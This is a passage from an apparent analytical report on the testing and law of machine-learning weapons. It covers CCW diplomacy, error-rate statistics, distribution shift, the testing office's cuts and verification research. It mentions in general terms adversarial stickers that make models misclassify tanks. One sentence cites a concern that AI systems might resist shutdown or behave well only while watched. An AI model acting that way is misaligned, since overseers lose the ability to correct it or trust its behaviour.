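The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but its definition a mixed success. Earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components. The adopted text describes it as a combination "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The Chair told delegates on August 31 that the new phrase "ultimately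 conveys the same meaning".

Sari doubts it. Designers normally build functionally integrated parts to work as one weapon, but parts that merely operate together could include a drone that spots a vehicle, a server that analyzes the image and whichever launcher is nearest. The combination might change from strike to strike. Since the definition depends on capability, it might also cover a sensor that could supply data for such a strike but never has, and states might have to review that sensor under Article 36.

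Such networks also make it harder to apply the rule of judgment at activation. A crew activates a loitering munition at a definite moment, but a network's sensors may run all the time while its software passes targets from one unit to another. The nearest thing to activation may be an officer's decision to let the network fire at all, perhaps days before a strike. If that officer can't foresee which parts will combine, other people will have to exercise some of the judgment later.

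### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. According to Løvold, a commentator who favors a treaty, a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening delegates had put square brackets, the sign of disagreement, around all the operative parts. They had also heavily qualified the protocol's purpose, so that it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

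At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The argument over "codify" matters to what the law already requires. If states agree that an instrument codifies existing law, that is evidence that its rules bind even states that never join it. If they agree that it creates new law, it binds only those that join, and lawyers may infer that the old law did not require as much. The conference did not settle this question or the instrument's legal force, so a court deciding whether the crew in the farmland broke the law would still have to rely mainly on Article 57.

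## What testing can prove about a learned weapon

If the law requires people to judge a weapon when they switch it on, they need to know how often it will make mistakes. For a learned weapon, most of that knowledge comes from tests. Commanders must use the model's results on the vehicles in those tests to predict how it will handle the vehicles it meets in the field. Statistics can support that prediction, but only under conditions that tend not to hold in war.

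### From a clean test to a claim about use

Suppose testers show the loitering munition 3,000 civilian vehicles and it flags none of them. Its true false-positive rate may still be above zero, because a model that wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in 10,000 would usually pass the same test. The result is useful for estimating how high the true rate could be before a test with no errors would be surprising.

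Call the true rate p. If the trials are independent, the model gets one vehicle right with probability 1 − p, and n vehicles in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally treat a result as surprising if its probability is below 5 percent, so the highest rate that still fits a clean test satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

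p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 3,000 vehicles without an error, the 95 percent upper bound on the false-positive rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test in 20 would come out clean. (That is not the same as a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 0.1 percent, although people often read it that way.)

Suppose a crew sends munitions with this model over an area with 500 civilian vehicles, and the munitions strike whatever the model flags. If the model wrongly flags 0.1 percent of civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent. To show that this chance is at most 5 percent, testers would need about 29,000 trials without an error, or 58 for every civilian vehicle in the area. A single error in the original 3,000 trials would raise the bound on the error rate to about 0.16 percent.

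The bound is deliberately pessimistic, whereas the proportionality rule concerns the harm an attacker expects. Although the test report shows zero errors, a formula of Laplace's, which treats every possible error rate as equally likely before the test, gives an estimated rate of one in 3,002. The chance of at least one wrongful strike among the 500 vehicles is then about 14 percent. Article 57 doesn't specify which figure a commander should use, but the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets seems to favor the more cautious one.

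It is easy to count test images as independent trials when they are not. A minute of video of one truck yields hundreds of frames, but a model that gets the first frame right will probably get the others right too. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) used a military test set of 3,316 frames from only 80 videos. If all the frames in each video succeeded or failed together, a test with no errors on that set would count as only 80 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate would be nearly 4 percent instead of 0.09 percent.

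### The same model over a busier road

As in the earlier example of 300 trucks and three tanks, the share of strikes that hit civilians depends on the mix of vehicles in the area:

share of strikes on civilian vehicles = (civilian vehicles × false-positive rate) ÷ (civilian vehicles × false-positive rate + military vehicles × detection rate)

Take a model that detects 95 percent of military vehicles and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

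| Vehicles in the area | Military | Expected strikes on military vehicles | Expected strikes on civilian vehicles | Share of strikes on civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 1.0 | about 9% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 4.75 | 5.0 | about 51% |

The model's test scores would be the same in both settings. If five of the ten military vehicles in the smaller group drive away before the munitions arrive, the share of strikes on civilians rises from about 9 to about 17 percent.

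CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that the technical measures used in Pentagon testing may not correlate directly with a system's performance in operations. A contractor can truthfully advertise that a weapon is 99.9 percent accurate on civilian vehicles, even if it hits civilians more often than soldiers on roads where civilian vehicles vastly outnumber military ones.

### What happens when conditions change

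All these calculations assume that the vehicles in the test are a fair sample of those the weapon will encounter. Distribution shift breaks that assumption, and testing more vehicles under the old conditions hardly helps.

In *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025), Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, including researchers from the Defense Department and West Point, measured how much weather alone can affect a detector's performance. They used a simulator to produce images of a city seen from directly above, and trained six copies of the same detector to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction. Each copy was trained on 1,000 images, one copy in clear weather and the others mainly in rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves. The researchers then tested the copies in familiar weather and in mixtures of several kinds of bad weather. The table gives results for four of the copies on the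 hardest mixture. Precision is the share of a detector's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds.

| Training weather | Precision, familiar weather | Precision, mixed weather | Recall, familiar weather | Recall, mixed weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75% | 16% | 62% | 14% |
| Snow | 75% | 44% | 69% | 26% |
| Rain | 75% | 46% | 65% | 25% |
| Fog | 73% | 40% | 62% | 25% |

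The copy that had seen only clear weather went from being right three times in four to about one time in six. Its score in familiar weather was about the same as the other copies', so nobody could have predicted the drop from that score. The researchers also learned rules for discarding suspicious detections, which raised that copy's precision in the hardest mixture to 54 percent with almost no loss of recall. These figures don't estimate how often a weapon would hit civilians, because the images were simulated and mistaking a bush for a building counted as an error.

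Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of detectors trained on civilian pictures. They used real footage of tanks, armored vehicles, cars and people from a French military site and from snowy ground near Kongsberg in Norway. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3 percent, a score that combines how many objects a model finds with how often its detections are correct. None reached 10 percent on a stricter measure for small objects seen from the air. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved results from the air but worsened them from the ground.

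The study didn't compare its models with ones trained on military footage, so it doesn't measure a drop in performance. Some of the low scores also came from harmless disagreements, such as when a model drew its box around a tank but left out the gun barrel. But the models had an easier task than a weapon would, because the researchers merged tanks and family cars into a single "vehicle" class. The researchers concluded that training on military data is still crucial.

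Tests on radar images show how a model can score well for the wrong reason. For decades researchers have tested recognition on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten kinds of vehicle, most of them military, that two American defense research agencies developed in the 1990s. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that current networks are about 99 percent accurate on MSTAR under standard conditions. But earlier researchers had trained a network only on the ground around the vehicles, and it still beat chance. The vehicles stood in a single grass field, and the background contained some information about which vehicle was in the picture. In a study of a newer collection with five kinds of scene, models trained on simple scenes had very low accuracy on cluttered ones. The same study varied the angle from which the radar looks down and found that accuracy depends on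 how close the test angle is to the nearest training angle, not on how many angles the training covered.

This is the churned-mud problem from the first section, and a test in the same field can't detect it. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of radar recognition, reports that camouflage and even small changes in angle can alter how a vehicle appears.

The pattern recurs elsewhere:

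- *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) ran one infrared model on four datasets, including satellite images of tiny ships. On a scale where 1 means that the model marked exactly the right pixels, its scores ranged from 0.608 to 0.001.
- *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested models that look for whatever a user names in words. Their scores were highest on the cleanest set of aerial images and fell sharply on sets with tiny objects or many similar types of vehicle.
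- *SULAND v2* (2026) tested detectors that look for landmines on the ground's surface. The ranking of the detectors changed between familiar and unfamiliar settings, and larger models were not consistently more robust.

The landmine result should worry weapons buyers, because the model that performs best in tests on familiar terrain may be the wrong one to use elsewhere.

None of these studies measured a weapon in service, and armies with large collections of their own battlefield footage presumably do better. But the drops vary so much that nobody can correct a test score by a standard amount. The commander has to avoid using the weapon in snow unless testers have measured its performance there.

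Engineers can also monitor a fielded model with software that raises an alarm when the model's images stop resembling its training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares such detectors by speed as well as accuracy, since a drone may have to run them on its own small computer. Speed matters a great deal for a munition, because the alarm has to come before the munition dives at its target.

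### An enemy who looks for the errors

The rule of three assumes that errors occur at random, but an enemy can cause them deliberately. If an enemy finds a pattern of paint or metal that always makes the model classify a vehicle as a tank, and puts it on civilian trucks, the false-positive rate for those trucks is 100 percent, however many ordinary trucks the model classified correctly in testing.

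*SAIPAS* (2025) simulates physical attacks on radar recognition that are meant to work from any viewing angle, and evaluates them on MSTAR. An enemy usually has more reason to hide its own tanks than to endanger civilians, but hiding tanks can hurt civilians indirectly if the weapon's makers respond by lowering the confidence threshold to catch disguised tanks. The Pentagon's directive rightly requires tests against an adaptive adversary, but the result depends on how inventive the testers are. If they fail to fool the weapon, that gives no statistical bound on what a cleverer enemy could do.

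### When an update needs a new legal review

Retraining changes the numbers inside the model, so the old test results describe a model the weapon no longer uses. An update that trains the munition to ignore tractors may also make it slightly more likely to flag buses as targets. Article 36 requires reviews of "new" weapons but doesn't define when a modified weapon becomes new. The ICRC's rule for software changes would cover almost any retraining.

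Lawyers reviewing a weapon rely on evidence about what it strikes, so an update needs a new review if it could change that evidence. Fixing the battery display couldn't change it, but retraining for the same targets in the same terrain could. After such retraining, testers should repeat the tests and lawyers should check whether the results still support their earlier opinion. This might take only days if the testers have kept their scenes and equipment ready. A new class of target, a lower confidence threshold or a move from desert to farmland changes the intended use, so it needs a full review.

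The rule of three also applies if engineers try to avoid all this by showing that the new model behaves like the old one. If both models give the same answers on 3,000 civilian vehicles, they may still disagree on as many as one in 1,000 others.

Reusing the same test is also risky. A model with a true false-positive rate of 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of producing no false positives on 3,000 vehicles. If engineers try 20 versions with that same rate, and their errors are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will produce none, even though it is no better than the rest. Testers therefore need fresh vehicles for the final test, or at least a set that the engineers have never seen.

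War makes careful review harder to sustain. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) point out that a model loses accuracy as a conflict changes, for example when soldiers start to wear different uniforms. An army then has to choose between an old model tested thoroughly under conditions that no longer exist and a new one that has hardly been tested. Colijn and Podar also argue that even rigorous testing can't make autonomous weapons predictable. Several of their reasons, such as the risk that a system resists shutdown or behaves well only while someone is watching, concern much more general AI than a frozen image classifier, but their point about changing conditions applies directly to the munition.

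### Why artillery is different

The ICRC's doubts about relying on probabilities seem to apply to artillery too. Gunners know roughly how widely shells scatter at a given range, but not where the next one will land. If knowing only the odds made a weapon unlawful, armies would have to give up artillery. The law's wording allows for this uncertainty, since proportionality concerns "expected" harm and precautions need only be feasible. The United States also stresses in its 2019 paper that information in combat is often imperfect or missing, partly because the enemy is trying to deceive.

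Measured error rates are a better guide to performance in untested conditions for shells than for trained models. Gunners can use physics to predict how wind, air temperature and barrel wear push a shell off course, so they can adjust for a cold day even if nobody has test-fired the gun in that weather. Testers who know how often a trained model errs but not why can't make that kind of adjustment.

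Shells that miss also tend to land near the aim point, so a commander can check what is nearby. But the munition can make a mistake anywhere in its search area where there is a civilian object it could confuse with a target.

The biggest difference is that a model's errors may be systematic. Suppose its false-positive rate averages 0.1 percent across civilian trucks. That could mean that every truck has one chance in 1,000 of triggering a strike. It could also mean that the model always flags water tankers, which make up one truck in 1,000, and no other trucks. On a road with 20 water tankers, the first model has about a 2 percent chance of flagging at least one, while the second flags all 20. A test on 3,000 trucks might not distinguish the two models, and has a 5 percent chance of including no tankers. Sending more munitions doesn't average out the errors, because every munition carries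 the same model.

Artillery also has systematic errors. If a crew misjudges the wind, all its shells drift the same way. But an observer can see where the first shells fall and correct the aim. It is much harder to work out from one burning tanker whether the model reacted to its shape, its color or the mud on its wheels.

Probabilities can therefore be legally sufficient for a learned weapon if the crew has good reason to think that conditions match the tests and that nothing in the area is likely to fool the model every time. A crew over a desert it has surveyed might meet that standard. Over a market town with hundreds of kinds of vehicle that the model was never tested on, the crew would be relying on an average that may not apply to anything on the street.

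### The number the law doesn't give

IHL sets no maximum error rate for any weapon. The United States refers to "sufficient reliability" and a "very low rate" of false positives but gives no figures for either. Liezenga and colleagues say that what counts as "reasonable performance" in a military setting is an open question and depends heavily on context.

In 2011, trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a numerical standard to artillery. In considering the Croatian shelling of Knin and other towns, they treated shells that fell more than 200 meters from any military target they had identified as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeals judges rejected this standard in 2012 because the trial judges had not tied it to any evidence. The case suggests that a court is unlikely to set an error rate for learned weapons on its own, and that if it does, the rate may not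 survive an appeal.

A single limit on the false-positive rate would also work badly. The model in the earlier table has the same 0.1 percent rate in both places, but is expected to hit one civilian vehicle in the first and five in the second. A limit on expected civilian strikes per activation would make more sense because it would reflect the setting. But it still would not account for military advantage. It would treat risking one civilian vehicle to stop a missile aimed at a crowded ship the same as risking one to destroy a parked fuel truck.

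States could more easily agree on what a test report must contain than on a numerical standard. The report could give the number of independent trials, the conditions they covered, the upper bound on the error rate, and the kinds of object the testers never tried. Commanders and courts could both use this information.

### Who checks the tests in the United States

The American case relies on rigorous testing, so it matters who can do it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively and that the methods and tools are still emerging.

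An independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees tests of whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of testing scandals, and it reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. In December 2024 it issued *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

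Less than six months later, on May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support. Hegseth said the cuts would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year. The office then had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

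The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). By January 2026, the testing office had partly recovered to 45 authorized civilian posts. The number of weapons programs it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but the staff cuts don't explain the whole decline, because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended. There were still nearly four programs for each civilian post, compared with about two before the cuts. Staff told GAO that they had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both, and that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

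Some of the losses directly affect the testing of learned weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office abolished its directorate for emerging technologies and lacks the electronic warfare expertise it needs to judge how a weapon copes with jamming and deception. The office was also overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programs, and its staff worried that the services might use the fast track to avoid required tests. GAO described a risk but did not confirm that any faulty weapon had reached troops. The office has also set up new units for cyber and space.

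Outsiders can now see less of the Pentagon testing office's work. In an August letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has archived copies (POGO). The lawmakers also wrote that the Pentagon had not acted on any of the 13 recommendations in an earlier GAO report on its testing policies. Congress had already required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, and the lawmakers say GAO's audit shows the Pentagon isn't doing so.

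The Pentagon is meanwhile trying to field autonomous weapons faster. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". An untested target profile moves some of the risk onto civilians, though the trade can be reasonable for a radio or a truck. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Unless the test office grows again before then, it will probably have to check more learned weapons with fewer people who know how.

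## What robustness, verification and interpretability research can add

Tests cover only some of the scenes that a machine-learning weapon might meet, and an enemy can look for scenes the testers missed. Some researchers therefore try to prove that a model has certain properties for every input in a set, including untested ones. Others build software that flags unfamiliar images or shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output. The United States treats opacity and unpredictability as defects that such research can reduce. If they are instead permanent features of trained models, more research will not resolve the ICRC's objection to using weapons whose effects the user cannot predict.

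Researchers have made more progress on unpredictability than on opacity. They can sometimes prove what a model will do across a range of inputs even though nobody can explain how it works. But such a proof shows that the model meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must do, and someone has to write that specification.

### How much a picture can change

A change too slight for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a different answer. A robustness certificate guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the classifier's answer for a particular image. The best-known way to produce one is randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest possible guarantee for this method.

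Software makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. The most common answer wins. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The winning answer stays the same for any change to the picture smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

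Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values.

The formula works because a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. If the model answers "tank" for 99 percent of the copies, a slight move can't make it answer "truck" for half of them. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst case is a model with a flat boundary between the two answers, and R is the distance to that boundary. They assumed nothing about how the model works inside, so the method suits a neural network that nobody understands.

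With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two positions are 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of size R spread evenly over all of them alters each by about 0.003, less than one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Ordinary changes in a war zone are much larger. If a passing cloud darkens every value by ten levels, the change is about 15 in size, or 13 times the certified radius. If someone paints a truck with a patch that fills 50 by 50 pixels and shifts every value there by 100 levels, the change is about 34, or 29 times the radius.

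More computing doesn't help much. If the classifier gives the same answer for about 300 noisy copies, the rule of three puts p_A at 0.99 or higher with 95 percent confidence. If it gives the same answer for 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 2.0. The munition would also have to classify all those copies before it dived. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

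Researchers usually measure progress on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' model correctly classified 37 percent of test pictures with a certificate of radius 1.0, and 12 percent with a certificate of radius 3.0.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network whose scores can't change faster than its input does, so no small change to the input can overturn an answer with a wide enough lead. This guarantee is certain, whereas one based on random noisy copies is only very probable. Their largest network has two billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and received certificates of radius 1 on 22.4 percent of ImageNet pictures, up from 14.2 percent for an earlier network of the same kind. A weapon that has to separate tanks from a few other classes has an easier task. On small pictures in only ten categories, one of their networks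 classified 92.7 percent correctly, and 55.8 percent both correctly and with a certificate of radius 0.42.

When Cohen and colleagues raised the noise to certify their model against larger changes, its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 67 to 44 percent. A commander who wanted protection against tampering might therefore have to accept more ordinary mistakes, and the duty to take precautions doesn't settle which risk to prefer.

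A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a model which gives the same answer to everything would receive a certificate for every picture. If the munition's model mistakes a bus for a tank, that mistake may be stable enough to receive a certificate. A picture that an enemy has already altered can receive one too, and an enemy with access to the certificates can use them to plan an attack. Cullen and colleagues, one of whom works for an Australian defense research agency, conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives a user reliable information.

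Engineers could program the munition not to fire at any object that lacks a robustness certificate, and a lawyer could count this as a precaution. The safeguard would protect against tiny alterations to the camera's data, but usually not against rotation, a shifted viewpoint or a coat of paint.

### Proofs about every input in a range

Formal verification can cover other kinds of change. Engineers state a range of inputs and a condition the output must meet, and a tool either proves that the condition holds for every input in the range or finds an input that breaks it.

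If one unit of a network computes 2x − 3y, where x and y both lie between 0 and 1, its result must lie between −3 and 2. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, which leaves a range of 0 to 2. The tool passes such ranges forward through every layer. If the final range for the "tank" score lies entirely below the strike threshold, no input in the original range can trigger a dive. Often the calculated ranges are too wide to prove this, because they allow combinations of values that can't occur together. The tool then splits the original range into smaller pieces and checks each one, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

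Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed in July 2026. The table gives some results for the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN.

| What the network does | Values in each input | Conditions to check | Proved | Broken | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
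| Recognizes objects indoors while the camera moves slightly | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Detects objects (a simplified model) | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Recognizes traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifies photographs | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These shares show what the tools can handle, but they don't measure how safe the networks are, because the people who proposed the problems chose many of them to be hard. The collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 parameters each. When researchers first posed those problems, some took days and others never finished, but in 2026 three tools settled all 186 within 116 seconds each. Nobody has to understand the parameters to rely on the result. This is the best evidence that an opaque network can still be predictable.

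The photograph classifier has 138 million parameters, so size alone no longer prevents a proof. But each condition for that network concerns small changes to one photograph. The camera conditions are similarly narrow, covering movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter. A munition flying at 30 meters a second travels that far in a third of a millionth of a second.

The traffic-sign result shows that a network can score well on accuracy and still fail when its input is slightly altered. The three networks recognized between 82 and 96 percent of German signs in ordinary tests, but the tool found small alterations that broke 36 of the 45 conditions. No tool proved that any of the other nine held.

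Some proofs cover more natural distortions. In one set of problems, engineers attached a second network that slants handwritten digits, and verification tools checked whether a classifier still read the slanted digits correctly. The tools proved 64 of 72 conditions. An army could in principle use a second network to add snow or dust to images. The proof would cover only the snow or dust which that network produces, so someone would still have to show that the real thing looks like that.

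Verification tools are software, and a lawyer should not treat their output as infallible. In one competition, the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Many tools also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the chip in a weapon rounds its numbers, which can matter when a score is very close to the threshold. The competition's organizers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

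Verification tools could improve quickly. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was "vibe-coded", meaning that its makers directed an AI to write the code, yet it came close to the winner's score and gave no wrong answers in the main competition. But a better tool only checks the specified property sooner. Verifying small changes around each of 3,000 test pictures gives engineers stronger evidence about those pictures, but still very little about a vehicle that resembles none of them.

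### Recognizing familiar conditions

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about new objects rather than altered versions of old ones. Suppose engineers run the model on 999 pictures of civilian vehicles that they didn't use in training, and the highest "tank" score is 0.93. They then forbid a dive at anything that scores 0.93 or less. If the next civilian vehicle comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. The chance that it ranks highest, and so triggers a dive, is at most one in 1,000.

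The usual version returns a list of possible labels, such as "tank or tractor", and guarantees that the list includes the true label at least, say, 95 percent of the time. The munition could dive only if "tank" were the sole label. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but a bad model would give such long lists, or need such a high threshold, that the munition would rarely attack.

The guarantee holds only if the new vehicle comes from the same source as the earlier examples. Technically, the old and new pictures must be exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order. This condition fails if the old pictures show summer farmland and the new ones show winter farmland, or if an enemy has painted trucks to attract strikes. If only the mix of vehicles has changed, and engineers know how, they can give more weight to the kinds that have become more common. Other versions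 of the method adjust the threshold after each error, but engineers would discover many of a weapon's errors when it hit the wrong vehicles.

Even if the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over possible sets of 999 pictures. A different set would have given a different threshold, and there is about a 5 percent chance that the true false-positive rate is above 0.3 percent. The rate also averages over kinds of vehicle, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a model that flags every water tanker, like the earlier one.

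This method appeals to lawyers because its condition is explicit. A commander has to decide whether the vehicles in the search area are like the ones in the calibration set, because this can't be settled mathematically. The law already requires that kind of judgment at activation.

The shift detectors described earlier might help by stopping the attack when a picture looks unfamiliar, but no detector can work against every kind of novelty. A detector that rarely raises false alarms has to accept nearly all familiar pictures, so it will miss any new kind of object whose pictures fall among those it accepts. Engineers therefore have to make assumptions about what new objects will look like, and the enemy may know those assumptions.

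Some changes, such as a truck's return to civilian use, don't alter the image, so they won't trigger an alarm. Although an alarm is a good reason to abort, the lack of one is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Whether a crew needs an explanation

None of these methods shows why the model chose a target. To investigate this, engineers often use a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output. Such a map could reveal that the munition's model was responding to churned mud, but it doesn't show how the model used those pixels. If the map highlights a tractor's raised bucket, engineers may suspect that the model treats it like a gun barrel, but they would have to test more tractors to find out.

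Heat maps can also change when the picture barely changes. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats the map as a label on every pixel and certifies that small changes to the picture don't change the labels. A steadier map is more useful to an investigator who has to rely on it after a strike, but it may still misrepresent the model's calculations.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, divide opacity into two kinds. A system is opaque in practice if people could understand it given enough skill and time, and opaque in principle if nobody is in a position to understand it. They think virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Some of the obstacles they cite could disappear, such as mathematics that nobody has worked out yet. Others seem harder to remove,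 such as layers whose meaning people may be unable to identify.

Wood and Rebera argue that armies may use opaque systems, but only under strict conditions. An operator can learn what a system does well, where it struggles and what the signs of trouble are, much as a handler gets to know a dog without being able to read its mind. In their view, this familiarity matters more than an explanation, although explanations can help people acquire it. They still hold that, by default, a commander should not deploy an opaque system, and should never deploy one without a minimal grasp of its likely mistakes.

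The comparison with a dog handler works better for a system that a crew uses every day than for a munition that destroys itself. It also weakens each time engineers retrain the model, because the crew then has to get to know a different one. Still, both the crew and the civilians below should prefer a model that has passed thorough tests under the right conditions to one that merely gives plausible reasons.

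Test results are less clearly preferable to explanations when conditions differ from those tested, as when a crew fights in snow with a model tested only in summer. Knowing that the model relies on hull shape would give the crew some reason to expect it to work against a new background, but current explanations are hardest to check in those conditions.

### DARPA's search for guarantees

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on these problems for years. It started the Assured Autonomy program to provide continual assurance for vehicles and other machines that contain learned parts. In explaining why, DARPA (2020) described machine-learning technologies as "inherently unpredictable" and lacking the mathematical framework needed to guarantee correctness.

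A separate program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), sought to defend models against enemies who try to fool them. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defenses tended to work only against particular attacks, and the program sought defenses against broad categories of attack. Its researchers produced a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, and a dataset for studying printed patches that fool object detectors in the real world.

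By March 2024 the program was winding down, and DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes a DARPA official, Matt Turek, who said the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses". Turek also said that a sticker might make a model classify a tank as a school bus. Neither his account nor DARPA's summary includes an error rate. The tools improve testing by making it easier to measure how badly a sticker fools a weapon, but they do not guarantee robustness, despite the program's name.

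DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes a newer, more ambitious program of the same name (AIQ), based on the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system will do and when. The program focuses mainly on generative AI, so its results may not transfer to a munition's image classifier. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that the software company has a $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation framework and run tests for AIQ.

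Shafto, who heads AIQ, says in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a 2026 conference talk about the program's first year, that evaluation is almost entirely empirical, with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". This is a fair description of large models, but it is too strong for a small network with five inputs.

DARPA's CLARA program combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from stated rules. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, DARPA is doing this because machine learning alone is difficult to explain and verify, which slows its adoption for critical military tasks. If the combination works, engineers could inspect more of a weapon's logic, although the part that identifies a tank in a picture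 would probably still rely on machine learning.

### "Civilian" is not a set of pixels

Each of these guarantees depends on something people supply. Randomized smoothing needs an image and a size of change to that image, formal verification needs a range of inputs and a condition to check, and conformal prediction needs labeled examples. The law forbids directing an attack at a civilian, and no one knows how to write that rule as a condition on pixel values.

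Some objects cannot be distinguished by pictures alone, even in principle, because a truck carrying troops can look just like one carrying flour. A deterministic model that receives only the picture must give both trucks the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them, and no proof, certificate or explanation can change that. Engineers could add other inputs, such as intercepted radio messages, but they would then need a specification that also covers the messages.

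Even "tank" can't be defined in terms of pixels, so verifiers of image networks check whether small changes to particular photographs alter the network's output, and never whether the network recognizes tanks. But the five inputs to the collision-avoidance networks describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can specify exactly which situations call for which advice.

Defenders of learned weapons can reply that many military tasks are more like collision avoidance than like judging a truck. For example, a ship's defensive gun might use a small network to decide which radar tracks are incoming missiles, based on their speed, height, distance, heading and rate of descent. Engineers could require that the network never select anything that is flying above 1,000 meters, slower than 300 meters a second and not descending. This rule would protect a cruising airliner, and current tools could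 plausibly prove that the network obeys it for every combination of inputs. The 2026 competition included 12 cases in which tools had to check safety conditions for small control networks across the whole permitted range of states, and the best tools settled all of them.

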